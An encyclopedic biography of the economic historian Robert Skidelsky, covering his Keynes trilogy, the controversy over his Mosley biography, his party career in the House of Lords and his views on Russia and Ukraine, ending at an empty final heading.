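# Robert Skidelsky: biographer of Keynes, crossbench peer and critic of automation

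## Education, first books and university posts

Robert Skidelsky (25 April 1939 – 15 April 2026) was a British economic historian who wrote a three-volume biography of the economist John Maynard Keynes. He held chairs at the University of Warwick from 1978 to 2006 and sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the UK Parliament, from 1991. He was a life peer, meaning his title could not be inherited, and in his later years a crossbencher, meaning he belonged to no party group. He died of a brain infection at 86, according to The American Conservative's *Historian and TAC Contributor Robert Skidelsky Passes Away*.

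Most readers come to Skidelsky through his work on Keynes. The University of Warwick's *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky* (2026) credits his biography of Keynes with reshaping the modern understanding of Keynesian thought. It also mentions his lifelong interest in the moral and philosophical foundations of economics. He pursued this interest in his later books, on how much wealth a good life needs and how machines affect human work.

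Keynes (1883–1946) was a Cambridge economist who worked for the British Treasury in both world wars and helped to set up the International Monetary Fund. His main book, *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), gave rise to Keynesian economics, the view that total spending determines employment in the short run. When households and firms cut their spending, other firms sell less and lay off workers, who then spend less, and the economy can stay depressed for years. Keynesians therefore argue that governments should raise spending or cut taxes in a slump. Interviewed for C-SPAN's *John Maynard Keynes* (2002), Skidelsky added lower interest rates to these remedies. He explained that full employment for Keynes meant unemployment of about 4 per cent, since a government that aimed much lower would probably cause inflation. Skidelsky called himself a "reconstructed Keynesian"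 and thought Keynes had been naive about how far governments could keep politics out of economic policy.

### Oxford and *Politicians and the Slump*

Skidelsky was born in Harbin, Manchuria, to a wealthy family of Russian merchants. The Japanese interned him for part of his early childhood, and the family reached Britain through a prisoner exchange. He later boarded at Brighton College.

He read history at Jesus College, Oxford, and graduated in 1961. He then moved to Nuffield College, also at Oxford, where he completed a doctorate in 1965 and stayed as a research fellow until 1968. These dates come from the reference entry *Skidelsky, Robert 1939-*. He never took a degree in economics. In the C-SPAN interview he described himself as "an economically literate historian" and said the economics had been the hardest part of writing about Keynes.

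His first book, *Politicians and the Slump* (1967), grew out of his doctorate. It covers Ramsay MacDonald's Labour government of 1929–31, which took office a few months before the Wall Street crash and broke up in August 1931 over cuts to unemployment benefit. By then the number out of work had more than doubled. According to the Liberal politician Jo Grimond's summary in the *Spectator*, Skidelsky placed the Conservative and Labour parties on one side in 1929, backed by the civil service and business, and the Liberals and a few progressive groups on the other, including one around the Labour minister Oswald Mosley. An older account had described a conflict between a socialist party and a hostile capitalist system.

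On this account, the choice was between orthodox finance and public works paid for with borrowed money. The Liberals had campaigned for such works at the 1929 election, with Keynes's support. Mosley put his own programme to the cabinet in 1930 and resigned when his colleagues rejected it. Labour's leaders believed that capitalism caused unemployment and that socialism would end it, so they had no policy for running a capitalist economy in the meantime and fell back on the Treasury's.

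Reviewers in December 1967 read the book as a comment on their own time, when another Labour government had just devalued the pound. The *Times Literary Supplement* reviewer wrote that the problems of 1967 had "a lot in common with those of 1931", and Grimond called the book a tragedy about mismanagement of government that was still going on. *Skidelsky, Robert 1939-* quotes both reviews.

Historians objected later, arguing that the radical option had never been workable. In *The economic policy of the second Labour Government*, Ross McKibbin (1975) argued that MacDonald's ministers could in practice either drift, as they did, or deflate by cutting spending. No comparable country had yet tried to borrow its way out of the slump. Skidelsky's own writing contains some of the evidence for this case. In a passage quoted in Repeater Books' *Always the Ramsay MacDonalds*, he records the fear in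 the City of London that a large development loan "would seriously undermine international confidence", above all if a Labour government raised it.

The fear mattered because the gold standard required the Bank of England to exchange pounds for gold at a fixed price. If a big loan frightened investors into selling pounds, the Bank would lose gold and have to raise interest rates, which would undo much of the good that the public works did. Britain left the gold standard only in September 1931, after the government had fallen. Skidelsky told C-SPAN that leaving gave the country the freedom to cut interest rates and act on unemployment. A programme of public works in 1930 would probably have survived only if Britain had also left the gold standard or imposed controls on trade and capital.

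Parliament was less of an obstacle than it looks, because the Liberals, whose votes MacDonald needed, had themselves asked voters for a mandate to borrow and build. Both inter-war Labour governments lacked a majority, as Vernon Bogdanor noted in *Britain in the 20th Century* (2011). Skidelsky's criticism therefore holds as a judgement on what ministers were willing to consider, but is weaker as a claim that a bolder cabinet would have succeeded.

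Some writers have also questioned how Keynesian Mosley's alternative was. Daniel Ritschel reassessed it in a chapter of *The Second Labour Government* (Manchester University Press) on why no Keynesian revolution took place in those years. Ferdinand Mount, writing in the London Review of Books in 2006, credited Mosley with only "a smattering of Keynes". Mosley instinctively favoured tariffs, and Mount thought protection helped to deepen and prolong the Depression.

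Skidelsky held a research fellowship at the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, from 1968 to 1970. He published *English Progressive Schools* (1969), on schools that had broken with traditional teaching and discipline, and edited *The Age of Affluence* (1970), on Britain from 1951 to 1964, with Bogdanor. In 1970 he moved to Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies in Washington and signed a contract for a one-volume life of Keynes. Skidelsky (2003) recalled in *Confessions of a long-distance biographer* that he was to deliver it by the end of 1972, but he finished a book about Mosley first.

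### The life of Oswald Mosley

Sir Oswald Mosley (1896–1980) entered Parliament as a Conservative, sat for a time as an independent and then joined Labour. After resigning in 1930, he founded the New Party, which failed at the 1931 election. In 1932 he founded the British Union of Fascists (BUF), whose uniformed members were known as Blackshirts. The BUF took money from Mussolini and campaigned against Jews, especially in the East End of London. The British government interned Mosley in 1940. After the war, as Time's *Oswald Mosley* put it, he reappeared as an internationalist "preaching European unity".

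Mosley's career posed an obvious problem for Skidelsky after *Politicians and the Slump*, because one of the few politicians who had offered a way out of the slump had become a fascist within two years. Skidelsky approached him with both detachment and sympathy, treating him as a historical figure whose ideas deserved the same analysis as anyone else's and reconstructing his decisions as they had looked to him at the time. The New Statesman's reviewer, Stephen Koss, admired the account of Mosley's economic thought and found the biography "courageous in its readiness to censure or praise". Kirkus Reviews (1975) described its tone as "injured admiration for a great man squashed by mediocrities", but judged it indispensable for showing how much Mosley had belonged to his period and class.

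Skidelsky knew Oswald Mosley, whose biography he wrote. Mosley reviewed the book in the *Spectator*, under the title *Sir Oswald Mosley on doing it his way*. He remembered Skidelsky as the most incisive of his undergraduate opponents at Oxford, and wrote that the book had taken some of Skidelsky's time for twelve years and had reached conclusions "often favourable". His main complaint was that his post-war proposals filled only 6 per cent of it. In the memoir *Lord Robert Skidelsky* (2026), a former Warwick colleague recalls that an invitation to Mosley to dine at Nuffield's high table "did not go down well". Koss, reviewing the biography in 1975, wrote that it was in no sense official, although Mosley had given valuable help and, it seemed, some encouragement. Mount later called Skidelsky the authorised biographer, but Koss's review is the better guide because it was written at the time.

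The chapters on fascism caused the trouble. Skidelsky argued that anti-fascists who interrupted BUF meetings were at least as responsible for the violence there as the Blackshirts. He wrote in the first edition that Jews "must take a large share of the blame for what subsequently happened", and that an obsession with fascism had been "a Jewish malaise" of the time. He also argued that between 1932 and 1934 Mosley saw the Jewish issue as a liability and a diversion from his real task. In *Blackshirt*, a hostile review of a later Mosley biography, John Newsinger recalls that Skidelsky suggested Mosley would have been no more a traitor, had the Nazis won and he collaborated, than Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor who worked with the Allies after 1945. Newsinger thought the right comparison was Vidkun Quisling, whom Norway executed for collaboration. He complained that Skidelsky blamed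 Mosley more for wasting his talent than for becoming a fascist.

John Vincent, writing in the *Times Literary Supplement*, was less severe than some other early critics. He worried more that readers would get too favourable a picture of the fascism Mosley claimed to control than of Mosley himself. He also pointed out that historians in 1975 could get little hard evidence on the BUF.

Stephen Dorril's *Blackshirt* (2006), the biography that Newsinger was reviewing, supplied much of it. Mosley had always said that others ran the party's newspapers, but according to a former colleague he read the proofs of every issue, or checked them by telephone when he was away from London. The BUF's photographer remembered an order, after the Olympia rally, to fake pictures showing the Blackshirts as the victims. Mount concluded in the London Review of Books that Mosley wanted a violent opposition because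 it would make him look necessary, that the Communists were too few to provide one, and that open antisemitism could be relied on to provoke it. If Mount is right, Skidelsky treated the antisemitism as a reaction to hostility when it was partly a way of provoking that hostility.

Skidelsky could not have known everything that Dorril found, but the Blackshirt press's attacks on Jews had been in print since the 1930s, and a sceptical reader could have judged them without access to secret files.

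The electoral record also undermines Skidelsky's argument that a longer slump might have turned voters towards Mosley, as Mosley himself later claimed. Mount replied that Mosley made almost no headway in the districts with the worst unemployment, and that the 1935 election and early opinion polls suggest Labour would have gained instead.

After strong protests, Skidelsky toned down the remarks about Jews for the paperback. He later referred to "my unduly benign treatment of his later Fascist phase". Mount quotes the phrase but doubts that Skidelsky had fully understood Mosley even then. That admission does not undermine the case that Mosley had been a serious economic critic of the government in 1930, the part of the story that had first interested Skidelsky. Despite his contempt, Newsinger conceded that the book remained the standard life for three decades.

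### Johns Hopkins, North London and Warwick

The book appeared in the spring of 1975. Skidelsky left Johns Hopkins in 1976 and spent two years at the Polytechnic of North London, heading the department of history, philosophy and European studies. In 1978 he became Professor of International Studies at Warwick.

The reason for these setbacks is less certain. The Financial Times' *Robert Skidelsky, economic historian, 1939-2026* (2026) states that the Mosley biography "reportedly" cost him tenure at Johns Hopkins and shut him out of Oxford. An author note on the book site Margins, written in his lifetime, gives nearly the same account. Neither cites a letter or a committee's decision, or says which Oxford post he had hoped for. The dates fit, and so does a profile from around the time he retired, History News Network's *Robert Skidelsky*, which describes his appointment at Warwick as a gamble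 by the founding vice-chancellor, Lord Butterworth, when the effects of the Mosley affair were still being felt in universities. The book therefore very likely damaged his prospects, but the claim that it was the sole or deciding reason for a refusal at either university is only reported.

Skidelsky stayed at Warwick for the rest of his career. In the late 1980s the university decided to merge International Studies into the larger Politics department, and he concluded that he would fit in better with the economists. Not all of them were pleased, according to *Lord Robert Skidelsky*, whose author later taught a third-year course on economic policy with him. He moved in 1990 as Professor of Political Economy, and the British Academy elected him a fellow in 1994.

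Marcus Miller, an economist who marked the scripts for one of Skidelsky's courses, remembered him telling undergraduates how Keynes had fought the "Treasury view" of the early 1930s, the doctrine that government borrowing for public works would only take money away from private investment. Skidelsky's first book centred on the same dispute. He had stopped teaching by 2002, retired in 2006 as emeritus professor, and returned to the department in March 2023 for a panel on sanctions against Russia.

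## The three-volume life of Keynes

Skidelsky had promised a one-volume life of Keynes for 1972, but it became three volumes, which Macmillan published in 1983, 1992 and 2000. They run to about a million words. Skidelsky's main claim is that Keynes's economics came out of his ethics and his ideas about uncertainty, so a reader has to know about both to judge the theory.

### From one volume to three

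Much of the delay came from difficulty getting access to Keynes's papers. Geoffrey Keynes, the economist's younger brother, let Skidelsky see the personal papers at King's College, Cambridge. Richard Kahn, a favourite pupil of Keynes who held the copyright in the economic papers, refused him access to those. Kahn's research student Donald Moggridge was editing them for the *Collected Writings*, the Royal Economic Society's thirty-volume edition, and Kahn did not want the work delayed. Moggridge assured Skidelsky in July 1970 that it would not take him "even half a decade", but Skidelsky recalled that the last volume came out in 1989.

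Geoffrey Keynes was a difficult ally too. He had commissioned the official life by the economist Roy Harrod, published in 1951, and saw no need for another. Several times he read an article by Skidelsky, took offence and withdrew his permission. He once asked whether Skidelsky had any purpose other than to tell the world that his brother Maynard was a bugger. Skidelsky replied that Michael Holroyd's life of the writer Lytton Strachey had already revealed most of it, and that it would be better to set the private life beside the public achievement.

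Skidelsky began serious research at King's in 1977. Nicholas Kaldor, an economist who had known Keynes, in effect tutored him privately. Skidelsky had dropped mathematics at 15, and in 1982 he spent his evenings working through a Victorian algebra textbook. That autumn Kahn's embargo ended. The economic papers turned out to contain many unpublished philosophical manuscripts, and Skidelsky had to rewrite a central chapter in a hurry. The manuscripts also strengthened his belief that Keynes's early work on ethics and probability had shaped his economics.

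In November 1982 Skidelsky told his agent that the biography would need two volumes. He later made it three, because the first ended when Keynes was 36 and barely covered his economics. For part of the work he lived at Tilton, Keynes's country house in Sussex. He told PBS that Keynes had gone there to write his great works.

### *Hopes Betrayed*

The first volume contains little economics and ends with *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), the attack on the Versailles treaty that made Keynes famous. *Ideas and the world* (Skidelsky, 2000) describes Keynes as a product of Cambridge at a time when clever young men had lost their religious faith and cared more about intimacy than duty.

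They took their ethics from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that certain states of mind are good in themselves. For Keynes these were love, the enjoyment of beauty and the pursuit of knowledge, and he ranked love well above the other two. Everything else, including making money, was good only as a means. He carried this outlook into the Bloomsbury Group, a London circle of writers and painters that included Duncan Grant, with whom he had a love affair.

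The war brought this outlook into conflict with his job. At the Treasury, Keynes raised money for the fighting while his friends opposed it, and he applied for recognition as a conscientious objector. DeLong (2001), in *Me Reviewing Robert Skidelsky on John Maynard Keynes*, picks out an exchange from the book in which the writer David Garnett told Keynes in a letter that he was a genie whom savages had let out of the bottle for their own ends. Keynes agreed that there was a great deal of truth in this.

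Harrod had left out the application, Keynes's homosexuality and financial speculation, and Bloomsbury's contempt for conventional morals, as the historian Martin Wiener pointed out in the *American Historical Review*. Rowse was more forgiving in *Liberal Illusionist*. He wrote that Harrod could not have told the truth about homosexuality in the climate of his time, and that too many of Keynes's friends and relations were still alive to act as censors. He added that Harrod worshipped Keynes.

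The new frankness started an argument about whether a thinker's private life bears on his theories. William Rees-Mogg wrote in *The Times* in 1983 that Keynes's rejection of moral rules had led him to reject the gold standard, an automatic check on inflation. The economist Maurice Peston called any such connection philosophical nonsense, since a theory's validity does not depend on who thought of it. Skidelsky disagreed with both, answering Rees-Mogg that a correlation is not a cause and Peston that economics is not a science like physics.

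Skidelsky held that Keynes's theory rested on a vision of his age, and that readers need to know Keynes's state of mind both to understand how he reached the theory and to judge it. The claim about how Keynes reached it is convincing, and the volume supports it. On judging the theory, Peston's point largely stands, because whether a fall in investment causes unemployment depends on how economies work, not on Keynes's character.

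The American economist DeLong loved the first two volumes but thought Skidelsky overreached in linking Keynes's despair after 1918 to a Victorian fear of a godless society. DeLong argued that the slaughter at Verdun, hyperinflation and mass unemployment were reason enough for despair.

### *The Economist as Saviour*

The second volume covers 1920 to 1937, when Keynes tried to restore the stability that the war had destroyed. He lost his first big fight, against Britain's return to the gold standard in 1925 at too high a value for the pound. At that exchange rate, exporters could compete only if wages fell. The authorities could lower wages only by restricting credit until unemployment forced workers to accept less.

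Skidelsky follows Keynes from *A Treatise on Money* (1930) to the *General Theory*. Households decide how much to save and firms decide how much to invest, and nothing ensures that the two amounts match. Orthodox economists expected the interest rate to fall until the two matched. Keynes argued that frightened people would rather hold cash than lend it, which keeps interest rates up, so incomes fall instead. The fall in income equals the fall in investment divided by the share of extra income that people save. If they save a fifth, a £100 million drop in investment cuts national income by £500 million, which is the fall needed to reduce saving by £100 million. The economy can stay at that level with many people out of work.

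Skidelsky thought this model only partly stated a view Keynes had held for much longer. In his early work, Keynes had treated probability as the degree of belief that the evidence justifies. Sometimes the evidence justifies no numerical probability. Nobody can calculate the price of copper in twenty years' time the way a roulette player can calculate the odds. Investors facing this uncertainty follow convention, and when the convention breaks down they rush into cash, because holding money lets them put off a decision.

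Keynes believed that people also hoard because they love money for its own sake, which, in the terms of Moore's ethics, turns a means into an end. Skidelsky wrote that Keynes, like the classical economists, saw depressions as the fruits of sin, but thought the sin was usury rather than extravagance. Full employment was therefore not Keynes's final aim either. Late in life he told the poet T. S. Eliot that public investment was only one way to achieve full employment, and that people could equally well consume more or work less.

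Economists have disagreed about this reading. Don Patinkin thought Keynes's central discovery was that changes in output bring saving and investment into line, and he criticised Skidelsky for adopting the interpretation of the post-Keynesians, a minority school that puts uncertainty first. Laidler, in *Skidelsky's Keynes*, mostly sided with Skidelsky, citing the many passages on uncertainty in the *General Theory* and the 1937 article in which Keynes explained to reviewers what he had meant. But Laidler also noted that by stopping in 1937, Skidelsky ended the volume at Keynes's most radical moment. Keynes later wrote, in his last published article, that classical teaching contained permanent truths.

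Naked Keynesianism's *Robert Skidelsky and the Many Lives of Maynard Keynes* (2026) makes the opposite complaint. It argues that Skidelsky restored Keynes the person but did less for the theorist, because he accepted that the theory rested on market imperfections and did not break with orthodox economics. This is hard to match with Patinkin's reproach if it describes the biography's account of what Keynes intended. It fits Skidelsky's view of the legacy better. He conceded in the second volume that the Keynesian revolution could survive only in the diluted form its reconcilers gave it, and in 2000 he wrote that governments should use discretionary policy very sparingly.

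Moggridge, whose editing had delayed Skidelsky, published his own one-volume life in the same year, 1992. Addison reviewed the two together in *How Left was he?* (1993) and credited Skidelsky with staying critically detached despite admiring Keynes. Laidler thought Skidelsky had entirely replaced Harrod and drew Keynes's personality more vividly than Moggridge, but found Moggridge often clearer and more accurate on economic doctrine.

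According to Laidler, Skidelsky's mistakes were mainly about economists other than Keynes. For example, he exaggerated Keynes's influence on Roosevelt's New Deal and overlooked Americans who had been discussing since the early 1920s how to use government budgets to steady the economy. Skidelsky came to think he had put too much economics in this volume because he was so keen to show he could do it.

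### *Fighting for Britain*

According to Thomas (2001), Skidelsky considered subtitling the third volume "The Economist as Prince" but decided that the story was above all about Keynes's patriotism. The volume covers 1937 to 1946, when Keynes had an incurable heart infection and spent most of his strength on Britain's finances. The New York Review of Books said that Keynes took on four great projects in these years and was at least partly defeated in each.

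In *How to Pay for the War* (1940), Keynes dealt with too much spending instead of too little. Arms factories were paying wages but producing nothing for people to buy. He defined the "inflationary gap" as the purchasing power the government had to remove, through taxes or saving, so that the remainder would match the goods available at existing prices. In the First World War, inflation had closed the gap. Prices rose two and a half times between 1913 and 1920 while wages lagged behind, so workers bore much of the cost. Keynes proposed compulsory saving, with the money returned after the war, so that people could still choose what to buy. The government rejected the scheme in 1940 but later adopted a small version, along with the rationing he had hoped to avoid.

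Skidelsky presented the pamphlet as the *General Theory* applied to an economy with excess demand. In *'They Mean us no Harm'*, McKibbin says this approach dominates the whole volume. Laidler disagreed with Skidelsky because Keynes had worked on the same mechanism with the economist Dennis Robertson in the 1920s. Laidler's argument is stronger, since the *General Theory* explains how output falls when demand does, and in 1940 output was close to its limit.

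The other three projects all depended on the United States:

- **Lend-Lease.** By the autumn of 1940 Britain had reserves of $400 million against debts of $1 billion. The United States agreed to supply what it needed, but wanted Britain to open its trade after the war and to keep Lend-Lease materials out of its exports.
- **The Clearing Union.** Keynes designed an international bank that would lend to countries short of reserves, so that they would not have to cut spending at home to pay for imports. The United States held most of the world's gold and did not want to put it at the disposal of debtors. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank instead, on lines closer to the plan of Harry Dexter White, a US Treasury official.
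- **The 1945 loan.** Keynes persuaded the new Labour government that the Americans would make a gift, in recognition of Britain's longer war. He came back with a loan, on condition that holders of pounds could freely exchange them for dollars. They did so, and the loan soon ran out.

Skidelsky suggested that Britain might have done better not to seek American help in 1945, and to leave the United States to pay for southeast Europe and the Middle East.

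The American edition was titled *Fighting for Freedom*. Skidelsky explained in a new preface that this title better reflected an alliance against dictatorship. The New York Review of Books found him "rather cagey" and suspected that he also feared offending American readers, who might take *Fighting for Britain* to mean fighting against the United States. Much of the book does describe Britain fighting the United States over financial matters.

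Skidelsky's treatment of White drew the most criticism. According to Times Higher Education's *Architect of a stable world*, Skidelsky thought the Keynes and White plans differed in large and important ways. He portrayed White as hostile to Britain and too sympathetic to the Soviet Union, for which White was reputedly an agent. DeLong (2002), in *Review of Skidelsky's John Maynard Keynes*, thought Skidelsky had overstated the gap between the two men, but still called the whole work "a superb intellectual biography". Laidler thought American national interest was enough to explain White's negotiating positions.

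Laidler's argument is stronger. Whatever White passed to Soviet contacts, any American negotiator would have resisted a scheme that committed the largest creditor to lending on such terms, and Congress would have blocked it. White had also formed his economic views independently of Keynes. In January 1932 he and two Harvard colleagues wrote a memorandum supporting active fiscal and monetary policy, which historians rediscovered only after Skidelsky had finished. Skidelsky cited a letter questioning the espionage allegations, but Laidler thought it had probably reached him too late to change his conclusions.

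The wider claim, that the United States used its money to reduce Britain's power, does not depend on White's loyalties. *Saving Capitalism From Itself*, in the Los Angeles Times, welcomed this claim as a counterweight to American histories that present the country as an innocent drawn into war. *Keynes was wrong*, in Prospect, wanted Skidelsky to go further and acknowledge how disastrously Keynes had deceived himself about Bretton Woods and the loan.

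The biography won five prizes. The second volume won the Wolfson History Prize, which the prize's own list, *History prize previous winners*, dates to 1992, though some other lists give 1993. The third volume won the Duff Cooper Prize and, in 2001, both the James Tait Black prize for biography, according to the James Tait Black Prizes' list, and the Lionel Gelber Prize, according to that prize's *2001 Gelber Prize*. Its American edition won the first Arthur Ross Book Award, which the Council on Foreign Relations announced in *Robert Skidelsky Wins Council's First Arthur Ross Book Award* (2002). Macmillan got its single volume, an abridgement, in 2003.

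### The 2008 crisis and austerity

When he finished the trilogy, Skidelsky believed that governments should balance their budgets over the economic cycle and run discretionary deficits only in emergencies. The 2008 financial crisis was such an emergency, and he wrote *Keynes: The Return of the Master* (2009) in three months.

In it he blamed the crisis on economic theory more than on greedy bankers or careless regulators, since both had acted on what economists taught them. According to the efficient markets theory, prices already reflect the available information, and according to the rational expectations theory, people make no systematic errors about the future. Skidelsky objected that both theories treat uncertainty as measurable risk. He wanted economists to rely less on mathematics and learn more history, and he wanted governments to keep investment steady and interest rates permanently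 low.

Skidelsky's historical evidence was that the world economy grew considerably faster between 1951 and 1973, when many governments followed Keynesian policies, than between 1980 and 2009. Unemployment and inequality were also lower in the earlier period, and inflation was not much higher. He gave Keynes a large share of the credit. In 2000 he had been more cautious, writing that the cold war and social spending had arguably kept employment full in the 1950s and 1960s. The comparison shows that Keynesian policy was compatible with prosperity, but not how much of that prosperity came from the policy rather than from post-war conditions that no government could have reproduced in 2009.

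Reviewers disagreed about his economics. The Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw, who admired the biography, called Skidelsky's economic knowledge "pedestrian and imprecise" in the *Wall Street Journal*. Carlos Lozada of the *Washington Post* doubted that economists' ideas run the world as much as economists like to think. His objection is fair, because the book blames a banking collapse on economic theories.

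After 2010 Skidelsky opposed austerity, the British government's policy of cutting public spending and raising taxes to reduce its deficit. In the Keynesian view, cuts in a slump lower incomes further, which reduces tax revenue, so the deficit falls by less than intended.

The historian Niall Ferguson, whose *The Cash Nexus* had been on the Gelber shortlist when Skidelsky won, attacked him in 2015. In *More Keynesian than Keynes*, published by Project Syndicate, he recalled Keynes telling a young American economist, "You are more Keynesian than I am", and said this was now true of Skidelsky. Keynes did change his advice when circumstances changed, as *How to Pay for the War* shows, so the charge would hold if Skidelsky had wanted deficits in an economy already at full capacity. But British unemployment was about 8 per cent in 2011, twice the rate that Skidelsky thought Keynes meant by full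 employment. Opposing cuts then was orthodox Keynesianism, and consistent with the exception for emergencies that Skidelsky had made in 2000. By 2015 unemployment had fallen considerably, and the case for further stimulus was more debatable.

### *Keynes for Our Times*

Yale University Press published Skidelsky's last book six weeks after his death, on 26 May 2026 according to London Review Bookshop's *Keynes for Our Times*. In *Keynes for Our Times*, an essay for the IMF's magazine based on the book, Skidelsky (2026) returned to the two ideas behind the biography: the difference between means and ends, and uncertainty that no calculation can remove. He drew three lessons from them. Governments should ask what economic growth is for and how much of it a good life requires, a question he thought artificial intelligence had made more pressing. They should put hoarded wealth back into circulation.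 And they should look for remedies for capitalism's failures before a war forces them to, as one did in Keynes's time.

Skidelsky drew the second lesson from Bretton Woods. He argued that the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency had made it too expensive and damaged American manufacturing, and that Donald Trump's tariffs were a crude attempt to correct this. He preferred the "bancor", the international currency that Keynes had planned for the Clearing Union, and thought that larger issues of special drawing rights, the reserve asset that the IMF creates for its members, could achieve the same result. That seems doubtful, because extra drawing rights would give deficit countries more reserves but put no pressure on surplus countries to spend theirs, which was half the purpose of Keynes's plan.

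The essay also leaves unresolved a difficulty in Skidelsky's account of hoarding. He calls it rational to hold cash when nobody can calculate the future, but he also describes the love of money as a disease. If people hoard from fear, a government can help by making investment and employment more predictable, whereas hoarding from greed calls for something more like the wealth tax he suggested.

Crocker (2026), in a review for the Society of Professional Economists, agreed that economics needed Keynes back and complained that a standard textbook at Cambridge now omits the Keynesian revolution. In the final chapter, Skidelsky proposes public investment, a job guarantee and taxes on wealth, but Crocker thought the arguments for them were thin and petered out.

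## The House of Lords and the Centre for Global Studies

### From Labour to the crossbenches

While writing his biography of Keynes, Skidelsky belonged to three political parties. He left Labour in 1981 and became a founder member of the Social Democratic Party (SDP), which four former Labour cabinet ministers had set up that spring. One of the four, David Owen, broke with Labour over its apparent drift to the left, according to *Facing the Future?*, a study of Owen's politics. Labour by then supported leaving the European Economic Community and giving up Britain's nuclear weapons.

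Most of the SDP merged with the Liberals in 1988. Owen refused, and Skidelsky stayed in the "continuing" SDP until it closed in 1990. Cole (2015), in *Fourth Party Fifth Column*, thought its members acted mainly out of loyalty to Owen and dislike of the Liberal Democrats, whom they considered unreliable and left-wing. The party wanted to stand for the "social market", roughly the idea that competitive markets need a framework of social protection, but the other opposition parties were adopting similar positions.

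Skidelsky became a life peer on 15 July 1991 and took his title from Tilton, Keynes's old house. Newspapers speculated that Owen had recommended him to the Conservative prime minister, John Major. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* dates his membership of the Conservative group from the same day, but most accounts date it from 1992, including *Never afraid to speak or to change his mind* (2026), a tribute by the Labour peer Baroness Andrews in The House. Joining the party probably reflected his economic views at the time. In January 2000, in one of his *policy statements*, he still saw a basic philosophical divide between the parties, with the Conservatives believing in lower taxes whenever these were prudent.

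After the Conservatives lost power in 1997, Skidelsky spoke for them in the Lords, first on culture and then on the Treasury. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop Serb attacks on Kosovo's Albanians. Skidelsky publicly opposed the campaign, and the party leader, William Hague, immediately removed him from the front bench. In *Recovering from Kosovo*, written for Project Syndicate after Kosovo declared independence in 2008, he said this had ended his "(minor) political career" and that he had wondered ever since whether he was right. But he still thought the 1999 war had prepared the way for the invasion of Iraq.

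After this dismissal, Skidelsky sat as a Conservative backbencher for another two and a half years before leaving the party in October 2001. The quarrel over Kosovo therefore explains the loss of his post better than his departure from the party, although The American Conservative describes the dismissal and his move to the crossbenches as a single event.

In 2015 Skidelsky backed Jeremy Corbyn, the left-wing candidate for the Labour leadership, for reopening the question of what the state should do and how to pay for it. His son Edward told the Financial Times that his father "felt no obligation to be consistently one thing or another". Andrews thought Skidelsky's intellectual life was much more consistent than his politics. His interest in Keynes was consistent, but his views on policy changed. In 2000 he wanted the rest of economic policy arranged to allow tax cuts, and after the 2008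 crisis he wanted governments to borrow and invest.

### Committees and speeches

Skidelsky served on the Economic Affairs Committee from 2006 to 2008, from 2012 to 2015 and from 2019 to January 2023. The committee questions ministers and outside experts and reports on economic policy. He also sat on the joint committee on the draft Financial Services Bill in 2011, when Parliament was rebuilding bank regulation after the financial crisis, and on a subcommittee on EU financial affairs from 2015 to 2018. He later claimed "uninterrupted service" on committees between 2002 and 2022. The claim is fair for most of that period, but UK Parliament lists no committee service before November 2006 and shows gaps after that.

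In the chamber he pressed ministers of both main parties on their reliance on Treasury orthodoxy, the target of his first book. His final speech, on 17 March 2026, was about youth unemployment. He ended with Keynes's 1933 line, "Look after unemployment, and the budget will look after itself", and urged the chancellor to be daring. The reasoning, as in his case against austerity, is that higher employment brings in more tax. This argument is strongest when employers are short of customers, as they were in 1933. Extra spending does less for young people who are out of work because they lack skills or are ill.

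### Russia and Ukraine

Skidelsky's speeches on Russia made him far more enemies than his speeches on budgets. He had worked for better relations with the country long before it invaded Ukraine. In the defence debate *Strategic Defence Review 2025*, Skidelsky (2025) recalled founding a UK–Russia round table in the early 2000s with the open encouragement of the prime minister, Tony Blair. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, he urged Western governments to test Russia's proposal for a neutral, federal Ukraine. Four days after the full invasion of February 2022, he and Owen signed a letter to the Financial Times arguing that Russia saw NATO on its borders as a security concern, regardless of how NATO saw itself.

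He gave the fullest version of his case in two speeches in March 2025. He argued that Ukraine was never going to win because the United States and NATO would not risk a war with Russia. In his view, British ministers who promised support until victory were therefore making a reckless and insincere commitment, and had ruled out diplomacy by calling Russia's actions "unprovoked" and "barbaric". He believed that Vladimir Putin wanted above all neutral states around Russia. He cited Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador in Moscow, for the view that Russia would not have invaded if NATO had not tried to draw Ukraine into a hostile alliance.

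Skidelsky wanted ministers to endorse a "compromise peace" that met the security concerns of both countries, with peacekeepers from neutral states under the United Nations. He supported continued military aid to Ukraine, short of anything that might widen the war, and thought an offer to lift sanctions could bring Russia to negotiate. He also accepted that Britain should spend more on defence, since it could no longer rely on the United States. But he thought the government's 2025 defence review greatly exaggerated the Russian threat, and he asked whether it took account of what permanent preparation for war would do to the country. He said he was perhaps the only member of the House who took this view. Whips usually put him last on the list of speakers, which he treated as "a badge of honour".

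Ministers and most peers believed that Putin would move on to other countries unless he failed in Ukraine. Skidelsky replied by citing the journalist Owen Matthews's remark that Ukraine's once-tiny army had fought the Russians to a standstill. This counts against fears of a Russian march across Europe, but Ukraine did it with Western weapons, so it is at least as good an argument for arming Russia's neighbours. The remark is also hard to reconcile with Skidelsky's own warning in October 2024 that a country of 36 million was facing defeat by one of 147 million.

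A bigger problem with his explanation of the war is that Ukraine was non-aligned by law when Russia took Crimea, though NATO's 2008 promise that Ukraine would one day join does support him. In 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and Ukrainian neutrality would not have settled that claim. Skidelsky also opposed Finland's entry into NATO. When Finland joined in 2023, it more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, and Russia did not respond with force.

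His argument about sanctions was stronger. He pointed out that Russia had found new buyers for its oil and new suppliers, and that its economy had boomed while the European Union's stagnated. But much of that growth came from war spending, as a Keynesian would expect, so it does not show that sanctions did Russia no harm.

The Financial Times reported that these views unsettled even his admirers. Felix Martin, who had worked with him, traced them to his Russian parents and a wish to reconnect with Russia, though "not in a rose-spectacled way". The American Conservative defended him as a believer in balance between the great powers and complained that critics had slandered him within two days of his death. His opposition to the bombing of Yugoslavia suggests a settled outlook, since he lost his front-bench post over it.

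### The Centre and its donors

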